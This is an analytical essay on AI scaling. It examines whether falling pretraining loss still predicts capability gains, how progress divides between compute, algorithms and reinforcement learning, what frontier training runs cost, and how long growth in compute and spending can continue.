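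If gw is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but if AI systems are speeding up the research, the line should stay steep or get steeper. A few months of data aren't enough to distinguish between these two explanations.

The break may also be partly an artefact. According to Mowshowitz, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has raised this worry. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small. The choice of text might matter too, because a developer that put more code into its training data would probably lower its loss on code even if its models got no better at anything else. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous things that companies tune. But results from open-weight models are somewhat reassuring. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open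 weight models improve*, compared their perplexity with their capability scores and got similar results whether the text was code, web pages or a miscellaneous collection.

Raschka points out that OpenAI plotted loss against time instead of training compute, which is the bigger gap for anyone trying to test the scaling laws. The 2020 paper predicted how much the loss would fall for each tenfold increase in compute, so nobody outside OpenAI can check that prediction for these models without knowing how much compute each one took.

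Even with that information, the result would be hard to interpret because, as Pachocki acknowledges, nobody knows the floor at which the loss on OpenAI's code will stop falling. Under the re-fitted DeepMind formula, the part of the loss above the floor halves with every 49-fold increase in compute. With that formula's exponent, the fall from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 would take about 5 times as much compute if the floor is 0.3, and about 37 times as much if it is 0.6. The exponent for code is surely different, so neither figure is an estimate of what OpenAI did, but they show that the same fall could reflect a modest increase in compute or a very large one.

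### What the loss leaves out

Kaplan's post includes a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. Anthropic and OpenAI each use their own code as the test text, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. As a basis for limits on AI development, however, Kaplan sees three drawbacks:

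- It doesn't register gains from reinforcement learning.
- A company can move the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test.
- If companies agreed to a limit on loss, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

A related problem, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, is that companies could use time spent waiting at a limit to find better ways to train models.

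The first drawback matters most for judging the forecast, and Anthropic's models illustrate it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its revision (which Kaplan calls 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out within about eight months of one another. They had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, so someone who followed only the loss would have missed the improvement.

Ivanov estimated how much of recent progress pretraining loss misses by measuring how quickly capability scores rise among open-weight reasoning models whose base versions have the same perplexity. Their scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent, so roughly half of the progress would have happened without any improvement in prediction. Ivanov isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies' closed models. At OpenAI, the share was probably higher than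 half from 2023 to 2025, when its pretraining loss barely changed, and lower in 2026.

Reinforcement learning still depends on pretraining, because it needs a model that sometimes gets the answer right; otherwise there is nothing to reward. Pachocki regards reinforcement learning as a way to harness what the base model has already learned, and credits GPT-4's ability to reason step by step with making the o-series possible. On this view, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 built on pretraining it had done by 2023.

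Reinforcement learning's benefits also seem uneven. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of ability and found none in the one based on WeirdML, a test in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind, which may be why. Epoch AI also warns that, within the same few months, companies did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and users let them use more computation on each answer. The index can't separate the effects of these changes.

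### Compute or better methods?

The 2021 forecast relied on growing computing resources. Kaplan now says that the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years has been algorithmic progress, meaning any improvement in method or data that reaches the same result with less compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at release, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is about 300 times the compute used for GPT-3. Outsiders had usually estimated that these models took more.

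*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress is about sixfold a year. If that rate held for three years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 would match a run of 2 × 10²⁸ operations using the methods of late 2023.

Suppose a developer's training compute grows fivefold in a year while its methods become six times as efficient. Its new model is as good as one that the old methods would have produced with 30 times the previous year's compute. Because the two factors multiply, it is natural to divide the improvement between them by their logarithms, which attributes 53 per cent to methods and 47 per cent to compute. If the developer's compute stays constant, all of the improvement comes from methods. Kaplan's claim about Claude is therefore not very surprising, provided that the compute in each training run grew slowly.

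The sixfold figure also makes gw's explanation of OpenAI's acceleration more plausible. Two years of progress at that rate is a factor of 36. A company that applied it all at once would see a sharp fall in loss without any unusual discovery, though some of the sixfold figure may have nothing to do with pretraining.

One check on the sixfold figure comes from Patel and Han (2026), who tried to measure the gains directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models using different combinations, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. Comparing losses would have been unfair because the training data differed, so they compared scores on ten fairly easy tests.

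They found that over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two improvements were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, or 1.9 times a year. A sixfold improvement each year would have made it almost 47,000 times as efficient over the same period.

Some of this huge discrepancy must arise because Patel and Han used only published methods and did no reinforcement learning. The tests were different too. The size of their models probably also matters a lot. Their largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3, and many improvements hardly help at that scale.

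Patel and Han make the same point about recipes. As models and computer clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and much research has gone into solving these problems. This work does little for small models that would have trained well without it, but it can determine whether a training run at the frontier is possible. Better data may instead help small models more, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text, whereas a large model can absorb almost anything useful. If so, the finding that data contributed over three times as much as recipes might not hold for frontier models.

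### Why the credit can't be divided

An improvement that helps only at large scale depends on both compute and algorithms. Davidson (2026) uses made-up numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* to show how this affects measurements of efficiency. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026, using better methods. The company calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it divides 10²⁶ by 3 × 10²⁵ and gets an efficiency gain of about 3.3.

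The company could also have tried the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ operations. In Davidson's example, the 2025 methods would then need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match the result, so the gain is only a factor of 2.5.

Both numbers are valid. The total improvement is a factor of 10, since the 2025 methods would need ten times the original compute. The company got a factor of 3 by using more compute and a factor of 2.5 by using better methods at the old scale, which multiply to 7.5. The remaining factor of 1.33 exists only because the company did both. It can count this factor as algorithmic progress, as in the first calculation, or as a return on compute, and the data don't determine which is right.

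In the example the overlap is small, and Davidson thinks it is probably small in practice, because companies are likely to measure their progress every few months, and compute doesn't change much in that time. Over longer periods the overlap can be large. Davidson imagines that mixture-of-experts models save only 10 per cent of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but are four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who compares the methods of 2020 and 2025 at the scale of 2025 will credit algorithms with the whole factor of four, even though most of that gain depended on a hundred-thousandfold increase in compute.

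Kaplan and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 scaling laws by holding the method fixed while compute grew. No developer does that in practice, so the history of frontier models is not a clean test of their formula. Any estimate that algorithms account for most of the progress may also depend on the scale at which it was measured.

### The compute that goes into finding better methods

Researchers improve algorithms mainly by running experiments, which also take compute. Kaplan can therefore say both that algorithmic progress has dominated and that compute is "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may hold steady the compute it uses to train its finished models while using more and more for experiments on how to build them.

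The role of experiments has become part of a dispute about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Claude was speeding up the company's own research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI probably caused most of the acceleration.

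Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts METR's estimate of AI's share at 80 per cent, and argues that it falls below 50 per cent once one allows for growth in the compute used for experiments. The argument uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

- speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If AI doubles the amount of research labour and experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the speed, the company must also double its experiment compute. Extra researchers are of limited use without more compute to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computers.

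The exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this particular equation. Also, if Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, thinks reinforcement learning could explain all of the acceleration. In a thread begun in 2024, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, they point out that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up in a similar way until late 2025. If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, one would have to explain why OpenAI's looked so similar when AI systems weren't yet good enough to help much with research. Perhaps Anthropic got large-scale reinforcement learning working later than OpenAI did.

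This seems to be a serious challenge to METR's interpretation, at least on the public evidence. But METR had much better evidence than the public does. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gave it access to internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the training compute used for each, which are the figures needed to work out how much each factor contributed. However, Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

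### Who saw it coming?

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on other questions, did worst, and both expected too little progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies came closest but were slightly too optimistic.

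Todd's forecasts were more bullish than most but still too low. Todd predicted that the best model would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September, models had reached 94 per cent. Revenue also exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July.

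Insiders missed things too. Greenblatt, whose equation Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. No one managed to predict which abilities would appear at which loss, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out when OpenAI released its figures. Pachocki could link a loss of 0.76 to breakthroughs in mathematics only after they had happened, and expects transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't say which.

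In 2021, Gruetzemacher and Paradice told their colleagues not to expect language models to plateau "anytime soon". The models kept getting much better over the next five years, so the forecast was right, and it was more accurate than most of the careful estimates people made later. It was also good advice for colleagues deciding which tools to learn.

The reasoning behind the forecast holds up less well. It was that more training compute would lower loss, and that lower loss would make models better. The first step has held in a loose sense. Loss has kept falling, with no sign of a floor, and GPT-4.5 showed that a larger pretraining effort could still lower it when many people thought otherwise. For the latest models, outsiders can't tell whether loss has fallen at the rate the scaling laws predict, because OpenAI's figures leave out the compute used for each one.

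The second step, from lower loss to better models, was the weaker one. Lower loss does seem to make models better, but other things turned out to improve them too. For nearly three years, OpenAI's models improved enormously while their loss stayed close to GPT-4's. Someone who saw only OpenAI's secret loss curve at the end of 2025 would probably have concluded that the sceptics were right.

The evidence therefore best fits a broader version of the forecast than the original. AI companies have kept finding ways to turn computation into better models, whether they use it for pretraining, reinforcement learning, experiments or longer reasoning. This claim is less precise than a scaling law, harder to prove wrong, and of little help in predicting the next change in how companies use computation. In 2021 the obvious trend to extrapolate was the size of training runs, yet some of the best models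 of 2026 came from smaller runs than outsiders had assumed.

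## What does it cost to train the largest models, and why has it risen?

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. To turn a figure like that into dollars, one needs to know how many operations a chip gets through each second and what an hour of its time costs. Suppose the chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour:

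- 10²⁶ operations ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds
- 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million hours
- 69 million hours × $2 ≈ $139 million

A single chip would need about 8,000 years to complete the training run, so developers use tens of thousands at once. With 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over three months.

Both the speed and the price vary a lot. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best with the 16-bit numbers common in this work. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. Engineers call the share of the maximum that it achieves its utilisation, and the example above assumes 40 per cent. Here is the cost of the same 10²⁶ operations at other rates:

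| Utilisation | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $93 million | $185 million | $370 million |
| 40% | $69 million | $139 million | $278 million |
| 50% | $56 million | $111 million | $222 million |

The highest figure for the same model is nearly seven times the lowest. An outsider's estimate of a training cost could easily be wrong by a factor of two, even if the number of operations is right.

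The number of operations is often a guess too. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov revises an estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models after learning that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov had earlier guessed, partly from the profit that Anthropic probably makes on running the models, that they had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per parameter. By the rule of 6, that comes to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Lowering the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, both fairly modest changes, cuts the estimate to about 7 × 10²⁵, a quarter of what it was.

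Nesov's estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000. He had first assumed that Anthropic trained the models with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but now thinks it used 16-bit. At $2 an hour per H100 and 40 per cent utilisation, training would have cost about $208 million under the old estimate and about $101 million under the new one. Two training runs with the same number of operations can therefore have quite different costs, even on the same chips, if they use different number formats.

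### The cost of chips a company owns

Rental prices are convenient, but a company that owns its chips doesn't pay them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, therefore estimated costs from both rental prices and hardware prices. They selected 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each came out between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked among the top ten for training compute at the time.

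Their preferred method charges each training run for the value that the hardware loses while the run is using it. Newer chips do more for the same money, which makes older ones worth less. The researchers assumed that a chip keeps about 72 per cent of its value after a year. For a run of a few months, the formula is approximately:

- hardware cost = value of one chip at the start × 0.322 × chip-hours / 8,760

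A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.322 is the yearly rate at which the hardware initially loses value. The value of a chip includes its share of the server and the network. The researchers estimated from the prices they could find that the rest of the server adds about 64 per cent to the price of the chip, and that the network adds another 23 per cent on top. A chip that costs $20,000 on its own therefore costs about $40,000 once it is ready for use.

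At $40,000, the formula gives a cost of $1.47 an hour, so 69 million chip-hours cost about $102 million. Electricity adds less than $6 million if each chip draws a kilowatt, including cooling, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8 cents. The total is about $108 million, compared with $139 million for renting at $2 an hour.

But the developer must first get the chips, and buying 30,000 of them at $40,000 each costs $1.2 billion, more than ten times the cost of the run under the formula. Cottier and colleagues found that a gap of this size was typical, and that it was sometimes much larger. They estimated that GPT-4's final training run cost $40 million and that the hardware used for it cost $800 million. The hardware cost is the better guide to who can afford to build a model, though the cost of the run is more useful for judging whether the model can earn back its cost.

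GPT-4 was the most expensive model to train in the study, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Estimates based on chip rental prices were about twice as high on average, but the researchers thought these were too high because developers usually own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The two methods gave much closer estimates of growth. By the hardware method, the cost of training a frontier model had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. By the rental-price method, the factor was 2.5. Errors that make every estimate too high by the same factor don't affect the growth rate, so it is more reliable than the estimated cost of any single model.

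The cost estimates are weakest for models trained on Google's own chips, called TPUs, which have no purchase price because Google has never sold them. For one version, the researchers estimated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and an open-market price of about $12,100 for an equivalent chip, and used a value in between. When they excluded models trained on TPUs, training costs grew about threefold a year.

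### What the money buys

On average, AI chips made up 44 per cent of the cost of a final training run in their sample, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, the network that joins the servers 17 per cent, and energy 9 per cent.

These figures leave out the people and all the computing that came before the final run. Developers try out designs on smaller models, restart runs that fail, and test and fine-tune the result. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of the whole development:

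| Component | Share of cost, counting staff's shares in the company | Share of cost, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Staff costs are hard to estimate from outside. The researchers counted the people credited on each model and guessed how much of their time they had spent on it. Their middle estimate was a fifth of each person's time for every model except Gemini Ultra. They assumed a typical person cost $330,000 a year. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, but its paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little. Google's cheap chips also make the staff share look larger.

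Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284, and the hardware cost of the whole development process rose from $4 million to $90 million. The share of development spending that went to staff hardly changed.

The $90 million figure for GPT-4 depends on an assumption about how much computing OpenAI used for experiments, so it can't show that OpenAI spent more on experiments than on the $40 million final run. The researchers didn't know the actual amount, so they assumed that the whole development of a model, including the final run, takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. They based this range on evidence about GPT-3, two open replications of it and Meta's computing infrastructure. The middle of the range is about 2.2, and 2.2 times $40 million is $88 million.

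The hardware method leaves out some costs, including those of data centre buildings and acquiring training text. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60 per cent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre. The method counts some of the rest, such as networking and electricity, but a company that builds its own data centres pays more than the method estimates.

### Why cost grows more slowly than compute

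Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives more recent growth rates. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold. The gap comes from better value for money in chips:

- growth in cost = growth in compute / growth in operations per dollar

Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen about 49 per cent a year since 2023. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives 3.4, almost exactly the growth in cost. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and performance per dollar did not rise steadily. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

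Over several years, training compute grows much more than its cost. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At fivefold a year, that growth takes 5.7 years. Over the same period, a cost growing 3.5-fold a year would rise about 1,300-fold.

The price of training any particular model has fallen. GPT-3's 3.15 × 10²³ operations would cost about $440,000 at $2 an hour and the speed assumed above. If chips keep getting better value at the current rate, a run that costs $139 million today will cost about $42 million in three years. The cost of training the largest models has risen because developers have increased compute much faster than chips have improved. The scaling laws gave developers a reason to do so, because multiplying compute by a given factor cuts the loss by the same percentage each time. Developers have bought larger clusters and run them for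 longer on each model. Cottier and colleagues cite an estimate that training runs were getting about 20% longer each year.

Epoch AI's 3.5-fold growth in cost is well above the earlier 2.4-fold, but the two estimates cover different models and periods, so the difference doesn't mean that costs have begun to rise faster. The older estimate starts in 2016 and covers AI models of every kind, including the board-game program AlphaZero and the image generator DALL-E. The newer one is for language models since 2020, when companies were racing to make them larger. The treatment of Google's TPU chips could also matter. With TPUs excluded, the older study's confidence interval was 2.4 to 3.7, which includes 3.5.

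The two growth rates produce very different forecasts. If the cost of the largest training run started at $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 and grew 2.4 times a year, it would reach about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027. If it grew 3.5 times a year, it would reach $4.7 billion. Cottier and colleagues used the lower rate and predicted that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. They also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

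A billion dollars would pay for about 7 × 10²⁶ operations at the rates in the first example. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a seventh of that, so they probably cost far less than either forecast for the largest runs. This shows that a model can be among the best in the world without being among the most expensive to train. The forecasts could still be right, because another company's run, or Anthropic's largest, may have cost much more. Nesov points out that Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of its models, so Fable, its most capable, could have used more.

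It also casts some doubt on the fivefold trend in compute. Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so the recent part of the trend relies heavily on outside estimates. If the latest estimates for the whole industry were four times too high, as Nesov's was, and the ones from 2020 were right, compute would have grown about fourfold a year instead of fivefold. The true correction is probably smaller. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, estimates for other companies may be closer to the truth.

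### One training run and a company's whole bill

Anthropic's training runs turned out smaller than expected, but its total spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. That quarter's spending is equivalent to almost $40 billion a year. OpenAI's compute spending has been growing about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI had committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

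The 2026 figures for Anthropic are unusually good evidence because they come from its filings to sell shares to the public. Its compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in one quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue, up from 48 per cent in the previous quarter (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). Estimates for earlier years are less reliable. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) repeats an Epoch AI estimate that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion of its $9.7 billion total spending on compute in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, the Anthropic figures rest on press reports, including projections that the company had called optimistic.

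The bill can grow fourfold a year even if the models need less compute than people thought. The simplest explanation is that training the released models accounts for only a small part of it. Anthropic's third-quarter bill was enough to pay for about 71 training runs of 10²⁶ operations at $139 million each, or 36 even at $4 per chip-hour. Anthropic released far fewer models than that in those three months.

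If Anthropic trained ten models of this size in a year, they would cost about $1.4 billion, or 3.5 per cent of a year's spending at its third-quarter rate. If their whole development took four times as much compute as the training alone, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues assumed, the cost would rise to $5.6 billion, or 14 per cent. These estimates may be too high, since several models can share most of their training. Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI both continue pretraining some existing models between releases instead of starting again each time.

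Reinforcement learning can't account for the unexplained spending either. backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, reports that McCandlish confirmed on Twitter that the figure of 10²⁶ operations includes training after pretraining. A larger flagship model would explain only a little more of the spending. If the first version of Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a case Nesov considers, it would have cost about $420 million, or 4 per cent of one quarter's bill. A single training run would need about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations to account for half of that bill.

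The rest must have gone mainly on serving customers and on research beyond the final runs. Public figures don't show the exact split, but serving is surely a large part. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17 billion in a single quarter, and a company needs more chips when customers use its models more. Research can take the larger share at companies with fewer customers. Awesome Capital cites an Epoch AI estimate that 58 per cent of the Chinese developer Z.ai's total spending in the first half of 2025 went on compute for developing and training models.

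Anthropic has begun to publish information about how it uses its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three measures that could help the public follow how fast AI is advancing. The company also plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that, in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI itself took about 12 per cent.

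Those are shares of one week's research compute and exclude what Anthropic used to serve customers. But even a small share of such a large budget can exceed the cost of training a model. If half of the third-quarter bill went on research, 6 per cent of that half would be about $300 million, enough for two training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

Research compute on this scale would be hard to fit into the older range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run. That range came from GPT-3 and similar projects, in which a team developed one model and put most of its effort into preparing for one large run. A company in 2026 runs experiments for many future models at once, and some of those experiments will never lead to a release. Dividing its research budget by the number of models it releases would give an average cost per model, but that average would be a poor estimate of what any one of them cost to train.

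Staff now account for much less of the total than compute does. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on employees in the third quarter, including $1.1 billion paid in shares. That was about a sixth of what it spent on compute. For the four older models, research staff cost from about half as much as the hardware to slightly more than it. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic's compute bill includes serving customers and its staff bill includes people who do no research. Anthropic's staff costs have still risen quickly, from $489 million in the same quarter of 2025.

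Anthropic's bill rose partly because it paid higher prices. It bought about $5 billion of its third-quarter compute under short-term commitments, which, according to its filing, cost "significantly more" than comparable multi-year ones. If the short-term compute cost, say, 50 per cent more, Anthropic's total bill for the quarter would have been about $8.2 billion had it used the same computers under multi-year contracts. It says it will replace the short-term capacity as its dedicated data centres open.

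## How long can computation and spending keep growing?

Anthropic's compute bill can't grow fourfold a year forever. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tried to work out when such growth would have to stop. They started from a 2018 finding by OpenAI researchers that the compute used to train the largest AI models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year.

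To turn the trend into dollars, they took the rental price of Google's TPU chips and assumed that the chips always ran at full speed. This gives $450 for 8.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about $1.65 million for GPT-3. Then they extended the line:

| Date | Cost of the largest model, if the trend continued |
|---|---|
| End of 2021 | $450 million |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, as much as the National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory |
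| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly share of US GDP |
| June 2026 | The whole of US GDP |

The dates hardly depend on the assumptions. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost would pass US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later. In a similar calculation for chips, the largest model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years by the end of 2025. If the world had ten times as many chips as estimated, this would happen in December 2026, because a trend that doubles every 3.4 months grows tenfold in under a year.

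Lohn and Musser correctly concluded that the trend would break within two to three years and might already have done so. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the old trend had continued, the largest training run would have reached that size around September 2022 and been about 10,000 times larger by mid-2026.

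Compute still grew very fast. Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 did five years earlier, which is a little over fourfold growth a year. Lohn and Musser had expected a slowdown rather than a sudden stop, with progress depending much less on buying compute. They thought communication between chips might be the main obstacle, since some experts doubted that developers could spread a transformer over many more chips than they already used. Their example of a very large system had 4,480 chips, while the largest clusters had more than 100,000 by 2025.

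### A thousand times more by 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report from 2025 that Google DeepMind commissioned, starts from the opposite presumption. It assumes that each trend will continue unless there is a clear reason for it to stop, and then looks for such reasons. These are its main projections:

| | Recent growth per year | For the largest models of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4 to 5 times | 10²⁹ operations |
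| Cost of the training cluster | 1.9 times | about $200 billion |
| Power for a training run | 2.1 times | about 10 gigawatts |
| Training text | 2.7 times | possibly more than all public text written by people |
| Revenue of the leading developers | 2 to 3 times | hundreds of billions of dollars |

The compute figure is about a thousand times what the leading models of 2025 used. Epoch AI found no technical obstacle that clearly rules out reaching it, and considered investment the largest uncertainty.

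So far, revenue has grown faster than this. Growth in training compute is harder to judge. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run about a year after its release. If the largest run had grown fivefold in that time, it would have used 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. A company may well have done a run that large in secret. But most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations, so it is no longer safe to assume that the best models follow the trend.

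### Outgrowing the chip supply

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may only reflect Nvidia's switch to a new generation of chips.

Most of these chips go to the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres: Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capital spending has been growing about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying this by the 49 per cent yearly gain in chips' performance per dollar gives the growth in supply:

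- 1.70 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5

Chip production also depends on parts suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, so a shortage would hold back every chip designer.

OpenAI's computing power nevertheless grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, because it used only a small part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI later estimated that the five leading developers together had the equivalent of about 6 million H100s, out of roughly 16 million in operation. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers, and older uses such as choosing which posts and adverts people see.

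This headroom runs out quickly. Suppose a company has 10 per cent of the world's AI compute and grows fourfold a year while the total grows 2.5-fold:

- share after t years = 10% × (4 / 2.5)^t = 10% × 1.6^t

Its share rises to 16 per cent after one year, 26 after two, 41 after three and 66 after four, and would reach 100 per cent shortly before the end of the fifth. From then on, the company can grow only as fast as the supply, however much money it has. If two companies of this size both grow fourfold, together they would use the whole supply in about three and a half years.

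In practice, the squeeze would come earlier, because other users won't give up their chips cheaply. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year, and Epoch AI suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were the main cause. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres and part of another, so some of its growth has come from chips that a competitor had bought for itself.

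A developer can also devote more of its chips to a single training run, but only up to a point. In 2025, a frontier run used about 2.5 per cent of the world's installed AI compute while it was under way. If training compute grows fivefold a year, supply grows 2.5-fold and runs don't get longer, that share doubles every year and reaches 80 per cent in 2030. If training compute grows fourfold a year instead, the share reaches 26 per cent. The upper end of the AI in 2030 projection therefore looks implausible unless chip output grows faster.

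Once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of chip output, their computation can keep growing fourfold a year only if chip output does too. Even if chips kept improving at the current rate, spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

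### Why not train for longer?

A developer short of chips could train for longer on the ones it has. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier training runs has grown by 40% a year since 2020, and that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

There is a limit to how long a run is worth making. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on a certain date. Starting earlier gives it more computing time, but commits it to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that methods become 3 times as efficient each year and that chips give 1.35 times as much computation per dollar, so together they improve about fourfold. For a run that lasts T years:

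- value of the run ∝ T × e^(−gT), where g = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4
- this is highest when T = 1/g ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

A longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later and finished on the same date. On the current trend, runs will reach this length in May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of August 2025 to September 2029. If methods instead improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the best length falls to less than six months.

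Once training runs stop getting longer, annual growth in training compute falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, unless developers add chips faster to compensate. AI in 2030 cites reports that frontier runs had already settled at around two months. If that's right, developers could still get a one-time gain from longer runs. Going from two months to eight would multiply compute by four, which is less than one year of growth at the old fivefold rate.

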